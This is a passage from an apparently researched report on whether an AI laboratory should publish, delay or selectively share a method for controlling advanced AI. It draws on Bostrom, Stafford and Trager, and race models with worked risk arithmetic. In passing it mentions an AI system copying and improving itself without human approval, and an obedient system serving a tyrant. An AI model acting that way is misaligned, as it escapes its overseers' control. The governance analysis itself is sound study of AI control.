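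This is an argument against publishing the design of an advanced system, but it can favour publishing a way to control one. If the laboratory's paper cut the six months to one month, a leader could be careful with a much smaller lead. The benefit depends on the method being efficient, because competitors in a close race would have little use for one that made their systems a hundred times slower.

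Bostrom thought openness about capabilities, meaning what a developer's systems can do and what it expects them to do next, would have mixed effects. It would help society prepare and help a government see when to take over a project. But it might also make the race more dangerous, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests.

He was more positive about openness about goals and governance. A competitor that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, so developers could build trust by owning shares in one another, starting joint ventures or pledging to develop advanced AI only for the common good. He treated sharing data much like sharing source code, with the added difficulty of protecting people's privacy.

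He supported sharing safety techniques regardless of how much weight a person gives to future generations, but his view of openness about science and code depended on that weight. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today might gain a great deal if AI that could extend their lives arrived sooner. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would worry more about the risk of extinction and less about delay.

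The case for publishing is also stronger if dangerous AI is still far away, because research published now will probably have spread by the time it arrives anyway. A project could therefore publish early and stop later, gaining the benefits of openness without narrowing the gap between competitors in the final stage of the race. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer that keeps the option of stopping publication cannot credibly promise to share the gains from advanced AI. The laboratory with the forty-page method cannot use this strategy, because its rivals have nearly finished their systems and need only the method to make use of them.

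### Where geopolitical rivals could cooperate

Bostrom's condition that safety techniques should not reveal too much else is hard to apply without looking at particular kinds of research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four of them. It begins with why rivals cooperate on strategic technologies at all. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. The country ahead in a technology may also share it to make itself safer, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

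The researchers then considered four ways cooperation on AI safety could go wrong. It could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival more than it helps the leader, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage or misuse. They rated each area as follows.

| Area of research | Advances capabilities worldwide | Gives a rival an advantage | Exposes sensitive information | Creates opportunities for harm |
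|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used to train the system. This mostly confirms what a developer has claimed, so it does little to improve anyone's AI. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a government that helped design the checks could build in a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

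Protocols scored best because they codify what everybody already knows. For instance, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident without telling each other how to build anything. The main danger is political, since states and companies often promote international standards that serve their own interests.

Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is riskier because somebody could use it to build a harmful system. Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, often use techniques to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may also require knowledge that governments keep secret.

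The researchers concluded that verification and protocols were the easier areas for cooperation, but they did not advise against the other two. They compared only the risks and did not try to measure the benefits. A low risk score is therefore not enough to make an area worth pursuing, and a higher risk might be acceptable if the research prevented a catastrophe.

Techniques for controlling an AI system are not among the four areas, and the laboratory's method would do badly on the first two criteria. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety advances can make systems more suitable for deployment. They also cite a safety technique that improves performance, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But they think a state could share a technique that reliably reduced the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human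 approval, if sharing it lowered global risk and revealed no sensitive information. Such a technique would be much easier to publish than one that makes a system carry out any instruction.

Even where cooperation is safe, governments have to be willing to cooperate. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) writes that the scientists and officials who heard Hinton in Shanghai nodded gravely but only appeared to agree. By the time the conference met again in July 2026, China and the United States were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures against each other's most advanced models, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

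### Power that nobody can check

In Hinton's argument, the laboratory is safe and its rivals are the danger. Another argument for publishing is that the laboratory itself is a danger, because a secret control method would give it power that outsiders could neither match nor inspect. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few people create AGI and decide its values. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI in a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, arguing that if everyone had AI powers, no small group could have an AI superpower.

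Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI, but he thought ordinary citizens might not be the ones who gained influence. If algorithms are public and computing power is scarce, influence goes to whoever can buy or control the most computers, roughly the governments and elites that are already powerful. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on a final idea, openness helps small groups.

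He illustrated the second possibility with a simple model in which building an AI requires several key ideas, and each researcher has a fixed chance of finding each one. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, and a team of ten has about a 63% chance. If three ideas are missing and nobody shares, the team is almost 300 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If others publish two of the ideas, the team is only about seven times as likely to find the last.

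The laboratory's method might be the last idea that several rivals need. Publishing it might stop the laboratory from dominating everyone else, but most of the people Musk wanted to empower would still not have a superhuman system. Publication protects people more by letting outsiders inspect the laboratory's systems than by giving everyone equal power.

A larger number of powerful AI systems would not necessarily keep one another in check either. Bostrom compares them to modern humans, whose competition among themselves did little to help the other human species alive at the time.

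### Errors that the inventors miss

A laboratory may believe that it has solved the control problem when it has not. Developers find out quickly if their system is less capable than they hoped, because it fails at its tasks, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe. Bostrom therefore expected wishful thinking to distort judgements of safety more than judgements of capability, and he thought outside experts could help correct it. He compared AI developers to researchers who make flu viruses more transmissible to study them. Epidemiologists, who understand this work but do not do it themselves, have questioned whether it is wise.

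Secrecy prevents outsiders from making a system more capable as well as safer, so openness does not automatically favour safety. Bostrom argued that it might, because outsiders may be more inclined than insiders to work on safety. Everyone benefits from safety, while outsiders have less to gain from one developer's success. He allowed that an exceptionally altruistic group could lose by letting less conscientious people join in. But he added that most groups will think they are exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are, which makes this a convenient excuse for secrecy.

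The argument for publishing that best fits a new and untested method is that critics can check it for mistakes. If the forty pages contain a mistake, the laboratory could lose control of its own system, whatever its rivals do. Critics have found serious flaws in many proposals for making AI safe, and they had to see the proposals to find them.

Publication could also spread a flaw to every system if reviewers missed it and every developer adopted the same method. Bostrom raised this concern about open development in general, because developers who use the same code are likely to build similar systems. Competitors who worked in secret might develop more varied methods, though some might have no working method. The laboratory could also show its work to a few trusted critics without publishing it, so the need for review is a stronger argument against complete secrecy than for complete openness.

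### Suspicion and the lure of a secret

The laboratory's efforts to keep its secret can draw attention to it, as the ban on *Spycatcher* did to the book. Bostrom warned that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire". Just tightening the rules for departing staff might lead rivals to guess that the laboratory had found something.

A poorly kept secret or a boastful press release could start a race and leave most of the competitors unsafe. Publishing the method would also draw attention to it, but it would help rivals control their systems. The case for publishing is therefore stronger if the laboratory is bad at keeping secrets, and much weaker if nobody outside suspects there is anything to find.

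Secrecy can also make rivals suspect the worst about one another. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The members agree in advance on the sensors and their resolution, so each can look for signs of danger without learning everything. A laboratory could likewise tell its rivals about its goals, its plans and who oversees it. This would address their fears more directly than a paper about a training method, and it would reveal less.

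### Open strategy, closed details

The most general argument for openness is that public discussion of risks and strategies, for any kind of catastrophe, helps people trying to prevent one more than people trying to cause one. Its advocates reason that defenders need a full picture of the possible dangers to set priorities and prepare, while an attacker needs detailed technical knowledge of only one. Technical details, however, can be more useful to an attacker.

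On this view, a statement's value is how much it raises humanity's chance of survival by improving preparation, minus how much it raises the chance of catastrophe by teaching bad actors. Discussion can attract funding and more scientists to a problem. It also lets people compare risks that secretive groups would study in isolation. Repeating an idea that is already public does less additional harm, although it can still draw attention to the idea. One defender of open discussion doubted that the world would be better if nobody had talked publicly about AI alignment, because much of the research might never have happened.

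The argument favours telling the public that an obedient AI system could serve a tyrant, which Ruthenis wanted to avoid explaining. But it also favours keeping dangerous technical details secret. The laboratory's forty pages are technical details that could both prevent an accident and empower an attacker, and the general rule does not cover information that does both.

Critics reject the neat division between strategy and detail because sometimes the hard part is seeing that something is possible, and the rest follows easily. They argue that publishing an idea can do harm even if an expert could have thought of it, since most terrorists and criminals are not experts and may pick up an idea they would never have had themselves. Critics also think that a little more dangerous information could make a difference, even though much is already available. Past bioweapons programmes struggled to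 produce usable weapons even when they had a suitable pathogen.

Their main alternative is to tell only the people who can do something about the danger. In biology, at least, these people are often few and easy to identify, so a private warning can achieve most of what a public one would, with less risk. They add that anyone who keeps the information secret can still publish it later, but can't take it back after that.

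A participant in the same debate pointed out that waiting can be irreversible too. If somebody had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to make it more secure at the start, programmers would not be struggling with decades of vulnerable code. AI developers might likewise build their products around a poor control method and find it very expensive to replace when a better one appeared.

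## The case for choosing the time and the recipients

The laboratory could publish its method in three years, publish only part of it, or give it only to certain people, rather than publish it all now or keep it secret for ever. A delay gives the laboratory time to arrange safeguards, but rivals may find the method themselves in the meantime.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Competitors find it easier to agree to share a prize when none of them knows who will get it. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives this as a reason to start international collaboration on AI early. But few people recognise the project as important at that stage, so Bostrom's proposal for the early period was modest. Under his "common good principle", developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity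 and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

Sharing is also easier because people usually gain less from the second half of a fortune than from the first. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 1, and each would value half of it at 0.71, the square root of one half. If each has a 50% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.5 to each of them and an equal split is worth 0.71, so both would agree to share. Once one company's chance rises above 71%, it does better by racing. A risk of disaster would raise that threshold. If the race had a 20% chance of destroying the prize, the stronger company would accept an equal split until its chance of beating its rival reached about 88%.

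On this argument, the laboratory should tell its competitors that control is becoming possible while their chances of winning are still roughly even. If it waits until everybody can see who is ahead, the leader no longer needs insurance against losing, which is what Bostrom calls an unveiling hazard.

An early start also helps because, while several competitors could still win, none of them can settle the future alone, so each has a reason to offer the others terms. A laboratory with an obedient superhuman system would not need anyone's consent. One member of the reading group thought everyone would support the common good principle before superintelligence existed, but that whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it. The member proposed entangling the competing projects so thoroughly from the start that no party could cheat and take control.

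Bostrom thought early openness might also persist, because researchers could come to expect it or developers could make promises that were hard to break. That would reassure competitors that they would share in the benefits, but it might also oblige a leading developer to keep publishing later, when doing so would help its rivals come dangerously close to catching up.

Early agreements can also leave people out. *Other Cooperation Mechanisms*, an appendix to an AI safety textbook, describes the veil of ignorance as a way to foster cooperation, but warns that such mechanisms could also lead to dangerous collusion among those with a stake in AI development. Two leading companies that did not know which of them would win might agree to split the prize and exclude everyone else.

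### Waiting for rules that somebody can check

If companies sign an agreement before they know who is winning, it must still hold once they find out. A company that signed when its chance of winning was 50% may want to leave when its chance is 95%. This is the main reason to withhold the method until there are rules about who may use a superhuman system, and inspectors who can tell whether anyone is breaking them. Fear of an accident restrains the laboratory's rivals, and publishing before the rules exist removes that restraint without replacing it.

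The laboratory could help build the inspection tools while keeping the method secret, since Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as one of the safer areas for rivals to work on together. But governments may disagree about whether inspections or concessions should come first, as they did over the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

Negotiations also take time, even after the two most powerful states in the world have agreed on the central rule. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. As Stafford and Trager (2022) recount in *The IAEA Solution*, other states then demanded something in return, and the United Nations General Assembly did not approve the final text until June 1968, about a year and a half later.

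The laboratory's rivals would keep working during such a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four rivals and each has a 15% chance per year of finding the method independently. The chance that at least one has found it is 48% after one year, 62% after eighteen months and 86% after three years. A rival that finds the method could publish it without any conditions, or use it in secret. The laboratory would then have given up the benefits of early publication, and it could no longer offer the method in exchange for a treaty.

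The laboratory can bargain with its control method only while the method is scarce and others still want it. A rival whose systems became far more capable could end that bargaining power, because it might use them to find its own method or decide to do without one.

A laboratory that delays publication should therefore decide in advance which conditions would end the delay. It might publish once inspectors can detect a large secret training run, or once it has good evidence that a rival also has the method. Without such conditions, the laboratory could easily persuade itself every year that the world is not yet ready.

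Publication would not immediately end the laboratory's lead, either. Bostrom points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may keep an effective monopoly for a while even after describing it freely. If a rival needed six months to make the method work, the laboratory could publish before the rules were complete and still have six months to finish them, though this would be a tight schedule for any treaty.

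### How many extra competitors the added safety is worth

Whether the laboratory should wait depends partly on how much publication would encourage a rival to enter the race. The following example is original to this report and uses invented figures.

Suppose a single rival has a 40% chance of entering the race if the laboratory withholds the method. If the rival enters, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster without the method and a 5% chance with it. The loss is 1 if there is a disaster, *e* if the rival enters and controls its system, and 0 if the rival stays out, where *e* is the laboratory's enmity towards the rival.

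If the laboratory withholds the method, the expected loss is the chance of entry multiplied by the average loss from an entry:

0.4 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × *e*) = 0.12 + 0.28*e*

If the laboratory publishes, the rival enters with some other probability, *q*, and the expected loss is:

*q* × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × *e*) = *q* × (0.05 + 0.95*e*)

Publishing does net harm when it causes a larger loss than withholding, which happens when *q* is greater than (0.12 + 0.28*e*) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95*e*).

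| Enmity (*e*) | Expected loss if withheld | Loss from each entry if published | Publishing does net harm once entry exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.176 | 0.24 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.525 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.95 | 35% |

At an enmity of 0, only disasters count as losses. Even if publication made the rival certain to enter, the expected loss would be 0.05, less than half the loss from secrecy. The advantage of publishing shrinks as enmity rises, but below about 0.10 publishing cannot do net harm, however many rivals it tempts to enter.

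At an enmity of 1, the laboratory thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it gains nothing from making the rival safer and loses from any increase in entry above the original 40%. An enmity of 2 is beyond the usual scale and represents Ruthenis's view that the wrong winner could be worse than extinction. Publishing would then do harm even if entry didn't increase, because the rival already enters 40% of the time and the method would turn some of the rival's disasters into victories.

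The same arithmetic shows what a delay would need to achieve. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and publication today would raise the chance of entry to 70%. The expected loss from publishing would be 0.7 × 0.525 = 0.37, compared with 0.26 for withholding. If a treaty with inspections could hold the chance of entry after publication to 45%, the loss would fall to 0.24. The laboratory would then do better to publish, but only once inspections had begun.

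The illustration includes only one rival, although the laboratory has several, and leaves out the chance that a rival will discover the method anyway. It also leaves out changes in the laboratory's own safety, which might improve if outsiders found mistakes in the method, or suffer if the laboratory hurried to stay ahead of a new competitor. The 5% figure doesn't account for risk compensation.

The result depends mostly on *e*, which nobody can measure. A company has a commercial motive to exaggerate *e*. A decision made on the public's behalf should use the public's figure, which could be much lower.

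### How fast a leader should go

While it waits, the laboratory also has to decide how quickly to improve its own systems. Bostrom considered the same problem in his discussion of enemy hazards, using a country that leads in military technology and knows its discoveries will eventually leak to its enemies. The country may still push ahead, reasoning that it can make new discoveries quickly enough to stay a few steps in front.

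Bostrom thought this could be a mistake for a country already far stronger than its enemies. Secrets may leak faster as the technological gap grows. If weapons come in generations, for example, a country might be unable to keep secret anything more than about one generation ahead of what the enemy has.

Suppose that is true, and a leader introduces a new generation of weapons every two years. After ten years it has the fifth generation and its enemy has the fourth. If it introduced one only every five years, it would have the second and its enemy the first. The leader is one generation ahead in both cases, but in the faster case both sides have far more destructive weapons.

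Some weapons may also reach a point where nobody can improve them much, and everyone else will then catch up with the leader. Bostrom therefore suggested that a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead throughout.

For the laboratory, this would mean using its control method on its existing systems before training much more powerful ones. Each new system would give rivals something else to steal or imitate, and the laboratory would gain little from a system that rivals copied within a year.

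Bostrom offered this advice for a country that faces little serious threat, but a laboratory only two months ahead is not that secure. To slow down safely, it also has to know how large its lead is. Bostrom suggested only that leaks might increase as the gap grows. If they don't, a leader that slows down gives up part of its lead without making the world's technology any less dangerous.

### A pact between the leader and the laggard

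A leader could also give its rivals an incentive to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager examined a deal in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares its other discoveries in return.

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager named their idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power safely and checks that they are not building bombs. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all parties promised to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology.

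Their mathematical model has two states, one ahead of the other. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for AI research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery brings an immediate benefit, which is larger for a state that has the discovery to itself. One discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI", but nobody knows in advance which one. The race ends when one state reaches it, and in every later round that state receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

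Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the last discovery before transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, both return to racing and never cooperate again.

The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of discoveries without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives only what the leader has tested. No court or world government has to enforce the pact, as long as each state expects to lose more from a renewed race than it could gain by cheating.

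Whether they expect this depends heavily on the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of leading to transformative AI. The pact holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more ahead, the leader stops sharing, because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other figures, the pact can hold over a wider range of gaps.

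The risk of a race also depends on the immediate benefits of AI. If they are small, a laggard that is far enough behind either drops out or accepts the pact, so a wide gap prevents a race. If they are moderate, the Goldilocks effect can occur. If they are very large, both states want to do their own research whatever the gap, and no pact will hold. Cooperation is easier when accidents would be harmful, because a leader may share with a laggard that has no hope of catching up just to stop it from experimenting.

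Cooperation can become easier when more is at stake. In the example above, a state that loses the race suffers a loss of 4 per round. When Stafford and Trager reduced this loss to 1, the laggard was willing to cooperate at every gap, but the leader never was, because it no longer feared losing enough to give something up for certainty.

A leader might prefer to pay the laggard in money, but a single large payment would not work without somebody to enforce the contract, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can also fail. A laggard that receives only money falls further behind, until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing shortly before it happens. The leader can foresee that and will stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so neither side signs. Sharing knowledge avoids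 this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race. In other cases that Stafford and Trager tested, though, only payments in money worked.

The states do not have to observe each other perfectly, according to *The IAEA Solution*. A laggard might cheat by doing research in secret while still collecting the leader's discoveries. In the model, it cannot benefit from its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose it. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if accidents are likely or damaging, or if transformative AI is a long way off.

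If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can promise to share one discovery at regular intervals instead. But an unlucky leader might have nothing left to share when a disclosure was due. The laggard could not tell bad luck from cheating, so the pact would collapse.

The nuclear precedent only partly supports the idea. Stafford and Trager believe that offers of civilian technology helped persuade many countries to join the treaty. But they also cite studies in which countries that received such technology were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

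The laboratory with the forty-page method would struggle to use this pact. Whatever it shares has to be valuable without supplying the last step towards the technology its rival is giving up, and the method is that last step. It could offer other things, such as new medicines or ways to control much weaker systems. But its rivals are only one discovery away from finishing their own systems, and the laggard in Stafford and Trager's example chose to race when it was that close. The laboratory would also need to agree with several rivals at once, whereas the model has only two states. Stafford and Trager did not include spending on safety, so their model cannot show how a control method would change the bargain.

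### When several people hold the secret

All of this planning is useless if somebody else with the same method publishes it tomorrow. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

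Everyone in this scenario means well, but any one of them can publish alone, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people estimate the value of an action, their average may be quite accurate, but the highest estimate will usually be too high, and the overestimate gets larger as the group grows.

Suppose five laboratories have the control method and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of release is 41%. With twenty laboratories it is 88%. In general, if each of *N* holders makes the mistake with probability *p*, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

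The assumption of independence makes a large difference. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities may well make the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same judgement, the chance of release would be only 10%. The true figure would probably lie between these extremes.

Requiring everyone's consent before publication would not solve the problem. If publishing would do good and each of the five had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the group would suppress a useful method 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

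One of three suggested remedies is for the holders of a dangerous secret to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This may resolve their disagreement, but they may not know who the other holders are, and discussing the secret can spread it.

A holder could also discount its own judgement, as sensible bidders do in auctions. They bid less than their own estimate because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. A laboratory that wants to publish should imagine that four others have the method and all decided not to publish it, and ask what they might have noticed. In one simple model, where a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, each of two holders should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do this sort of calculation in real cases.

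Holders could instead keep their own opinions but let the group decide, through existing laws and customs or by a vote. In the example of the five laboratories, a majority vote would lead to a harmful release only if at least three of them were wrong, which has a less than 1% chance of happening. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen laboratory decide for everyone would cut the risk from 41% to 10%.

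Scientists have occasionally organised this kind of restraint. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the research.

AI laboratories would find a vote harder to arrange. To take part, a laboratory would have to admit that it had a control method, and its rivals would learn that a solution exists. Bostrom and colleagues propose another rule that avoids this, in which a laboratory imagines how the others would vote and abides by the result.

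It is also unclear who should vote. If only holders of the method could vote, a laboratory that stopped looking for it because it seemed too dangerous would be excluded, which would tilt the result towards release. People affected by the decision might also reasonably expect a say. But it seems unfair to give a vote to a laboratory that intends to ignore the result.

The strongest evidence against this advice comes from history, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the United States was doing in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession.

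Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. They also suggest that earlier scholars deferred so much to authority that the curse might have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists today win prizes for being original and being first, so they may need more restraint than their predecessors did.

This answer does not apply equally to everyone who might have the method. A university researcher has strong incentives to publish and should probably be suspicious of arguments for publishing. Employees of a company that profits from secrecy face the opposite pressure, and if they defer to their colleagues, they may just be serving the company's commercial interests.

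### Releasing part of the method

The laboratory could first tell a few people it trusts, and tell more only if those people find no serious danger. Software companies release risky new features in much the same way, to a few users before everyone else. Unlike Ruthenis's list of chosen recipients, the laboratory's list would grow in stages.

The choice of recipients is a political question. Bostrom (2017) describes two views on who should be told what capabilities developers expect AI to have. Technocrats may fear that a wide public debate would produce more anger than understanding, as they think it did over genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy reply that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, technology executives and government insiders, who may be serving their own interests.

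Each new recipient also brings back the unilateralist's curse. If twenty people receive the method in confidence and each has an independent 5% chance of passing it on, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The laboratory might therefore tell many people about the risks but show the whole method to only a handful of reviewers.

The laboratory could also publish the paper with important steps missing. This works only if readers cannot infer them from the rest. The laboratory could test this by giving the shortened paper to a capable team that had never seen the original and asking them to reproduce the method. If they succeeded in three months, rivals probably could too.

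Stafford and Trager mention that a leading laboratory could release knowledge on a schedule, either by handing over all its research up to a certain date or by disclosing particular milestones at agreed times. If it promised to release a method after a year, the laboratory would keep a lead and its rivals would eventually have the method. But the rivals might not believe the promise if they thought the laboratory could use that year to make itself unbeatable.

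The laboratory could also let others use its system without explaining how to control it. Customers already use many AI models this way, by sending requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's computers. Stafford and Trager suggest this as a way to compensate a laggard. A rival government might get medical research and economic forecasts from the laboratory's system and have less reason to build its own. But the government would depend on a foreign company that could cut off its access at any time. And if it built its own system anyway, it would still have no way to control that system.

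Finally, the laboratory could give the method to an international institution, modelled on the IAEA, that would share it with states that promised not to develop or use the most dangerous systems. Stafford and Trager think such an institution could arrange exchanges of knowledge between rivals and help punish those that broke their promises. It would have to verify those promises before handing over the method, because a state that already had the method would lose little by being expelled.

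## Whether competition uses up the added safety

A rival that receives a control method might then deploy systems it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. In a race, this risk compensation might cancel much of the safety the method added.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from an AI governance research centre, introduces the problem with a puzzling scenario in which researchers find a way to align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. Every relevant company and government learns about it, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

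The tool runs a model that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out in a 2022 working paper. The model describes the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between making a technology safer and making it more capable or ready sooner. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, compares this to investing, where people accept more risk for a higher return. A breakthrough lets a company run the same system more safely, or a more capable system at the same risk as before. A company that chooses safety will fall behind if its rivals choose capability.

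### Two firms and one breakthrough

In an example invented for this report, two firms compete to build the better AI system. Each unit of performance adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and both firms run at 2 units, so the risk is 20%. Somebody then publishes a method that halves the added risk to 5 points per unit. If the firms stay at 2 units, the risk falls to 10%. If rivalry pushes them to 4 units, the risk returns to 20%. If rivalry pushes them as far as they can go, but nobody can build a system with more than 3 units, the risk is 15%.

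To see why the firms might go all the way to 4 units, suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, each firm values its rival's safe victory half as much as its own. Each firm's expected payoff was 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 before the breakthrough, and is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 afterwards if both stay at 2 units.

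But either firm could expect still more, about 0.69, by moving to 3.1 units while its rival stayed put. The rival's best reply would be about 3.6 units, and the two would keep overtaking each other until both reached 4. Each would then expect 0.60, the same as before the breakthrough.

The general result takes a little algebra. Let *r* be the risk per unit, *x* each firm's performance and *R* = *rx* the total risk. When the firms are level, a small increase in performance raises a firm's chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4*x*), and winning is worth *e*(1 − *R*) more than losing. The increase also adds risk at a rate of *r*, which costs the firm something only if it wins, or half the time. The firm stops where the gain equals the cost:

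*e*(1 − *R*) ÷ 4*x* = *r* ÷ 2, which gives *R* = *e* ÷ (2 + *e*)

The firms settle at a total risk of about 5% when their enmity is 0.1 and 33% when it is 1, however safe each unit of performance is. A better control method gives them more capable systems, but only lower enmity makes a disaster less likely.

### When performance reaches a limit

The firms cannot use up the added safety if they have no way to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation calls the point at which further gains become prohibitively expensive the performance boundary. With a limit of 3 units, the example gives these results:

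| Risk per unit | Performance of each firm | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 units | 20% |
| 8% | 2.5 units | 20% |
| 6.7% | 3 units | 20% |
| 5% | 3 units | 15% |
| 1% | 3 units | 3% |

A method that removed a quarter of the risk per unit would not lower the total risk, because the firms would use all the added safety to increase performance. Further safety research lowers the total risk only after the firms reach the limit on performance, so an improvement may need to be large to have any effect.

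Any safety improvement lowers the risk from firms that are already at their limit. Suppose the two firms were more hostile, with an enmity of 1. At a risk of 10% per unit they would like to run at 3.3 units, but they can manage only 3, so the total risk is 30%. The new method halves this to 15%, because they can't go above 3 units in response. For the less hostile firms, the risk fell only from 20% to 15%. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care much about safety. If companies are already fairly careful, only the largest improvements are sure to help.

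This is encouraging for a laboratory whose method removes nearly all the risk, but in AI the limit keeps moving. If it rose from 3 units to 4 in the example, the risk would return to 20%. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model omits the possibility that safety improvements encourage researchers to push the limit outwards, and expects some risk compensation if they do, though probably less than among firms far from the limit. A control method might also raise the limit directly, since a system that ignores its instructions cannot do much useful work.

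### How total risk could rise

In the model by Trager and his co-authors, competition can leave the world in more danger after a safety improvement than before it, but only if the improvement makes every level of performance safer and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers these conditions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely in practice.

The result depends heavily on the formula for a firm's chance of winning. Suppose that chance depends on how many units the firm is ahead, rather than on its share of the total, and the figures are adjusted so that both firms still start at 2 units and a risk of 20%. The total risk is then 1 − 8*r*, where *r* is the risk per unit. Halving *r* leads the firms to move to 12 units each, which raises the total risk to 60%. This happens only if the technology can improve far beyond its starting level; with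 a limit of 3 units, the total risk is 15%, as before.

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found another way for total risk to rise. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and has a chance of moving up in every period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is perfectly safe, so a patient state may be able to win without any risk.

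In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states use the most powerful version if it catches up. Below 17%, both always use the most powerful version. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore remove all of the states' restraint. Further cuts would help, because the states would already be taking the largest risks available.

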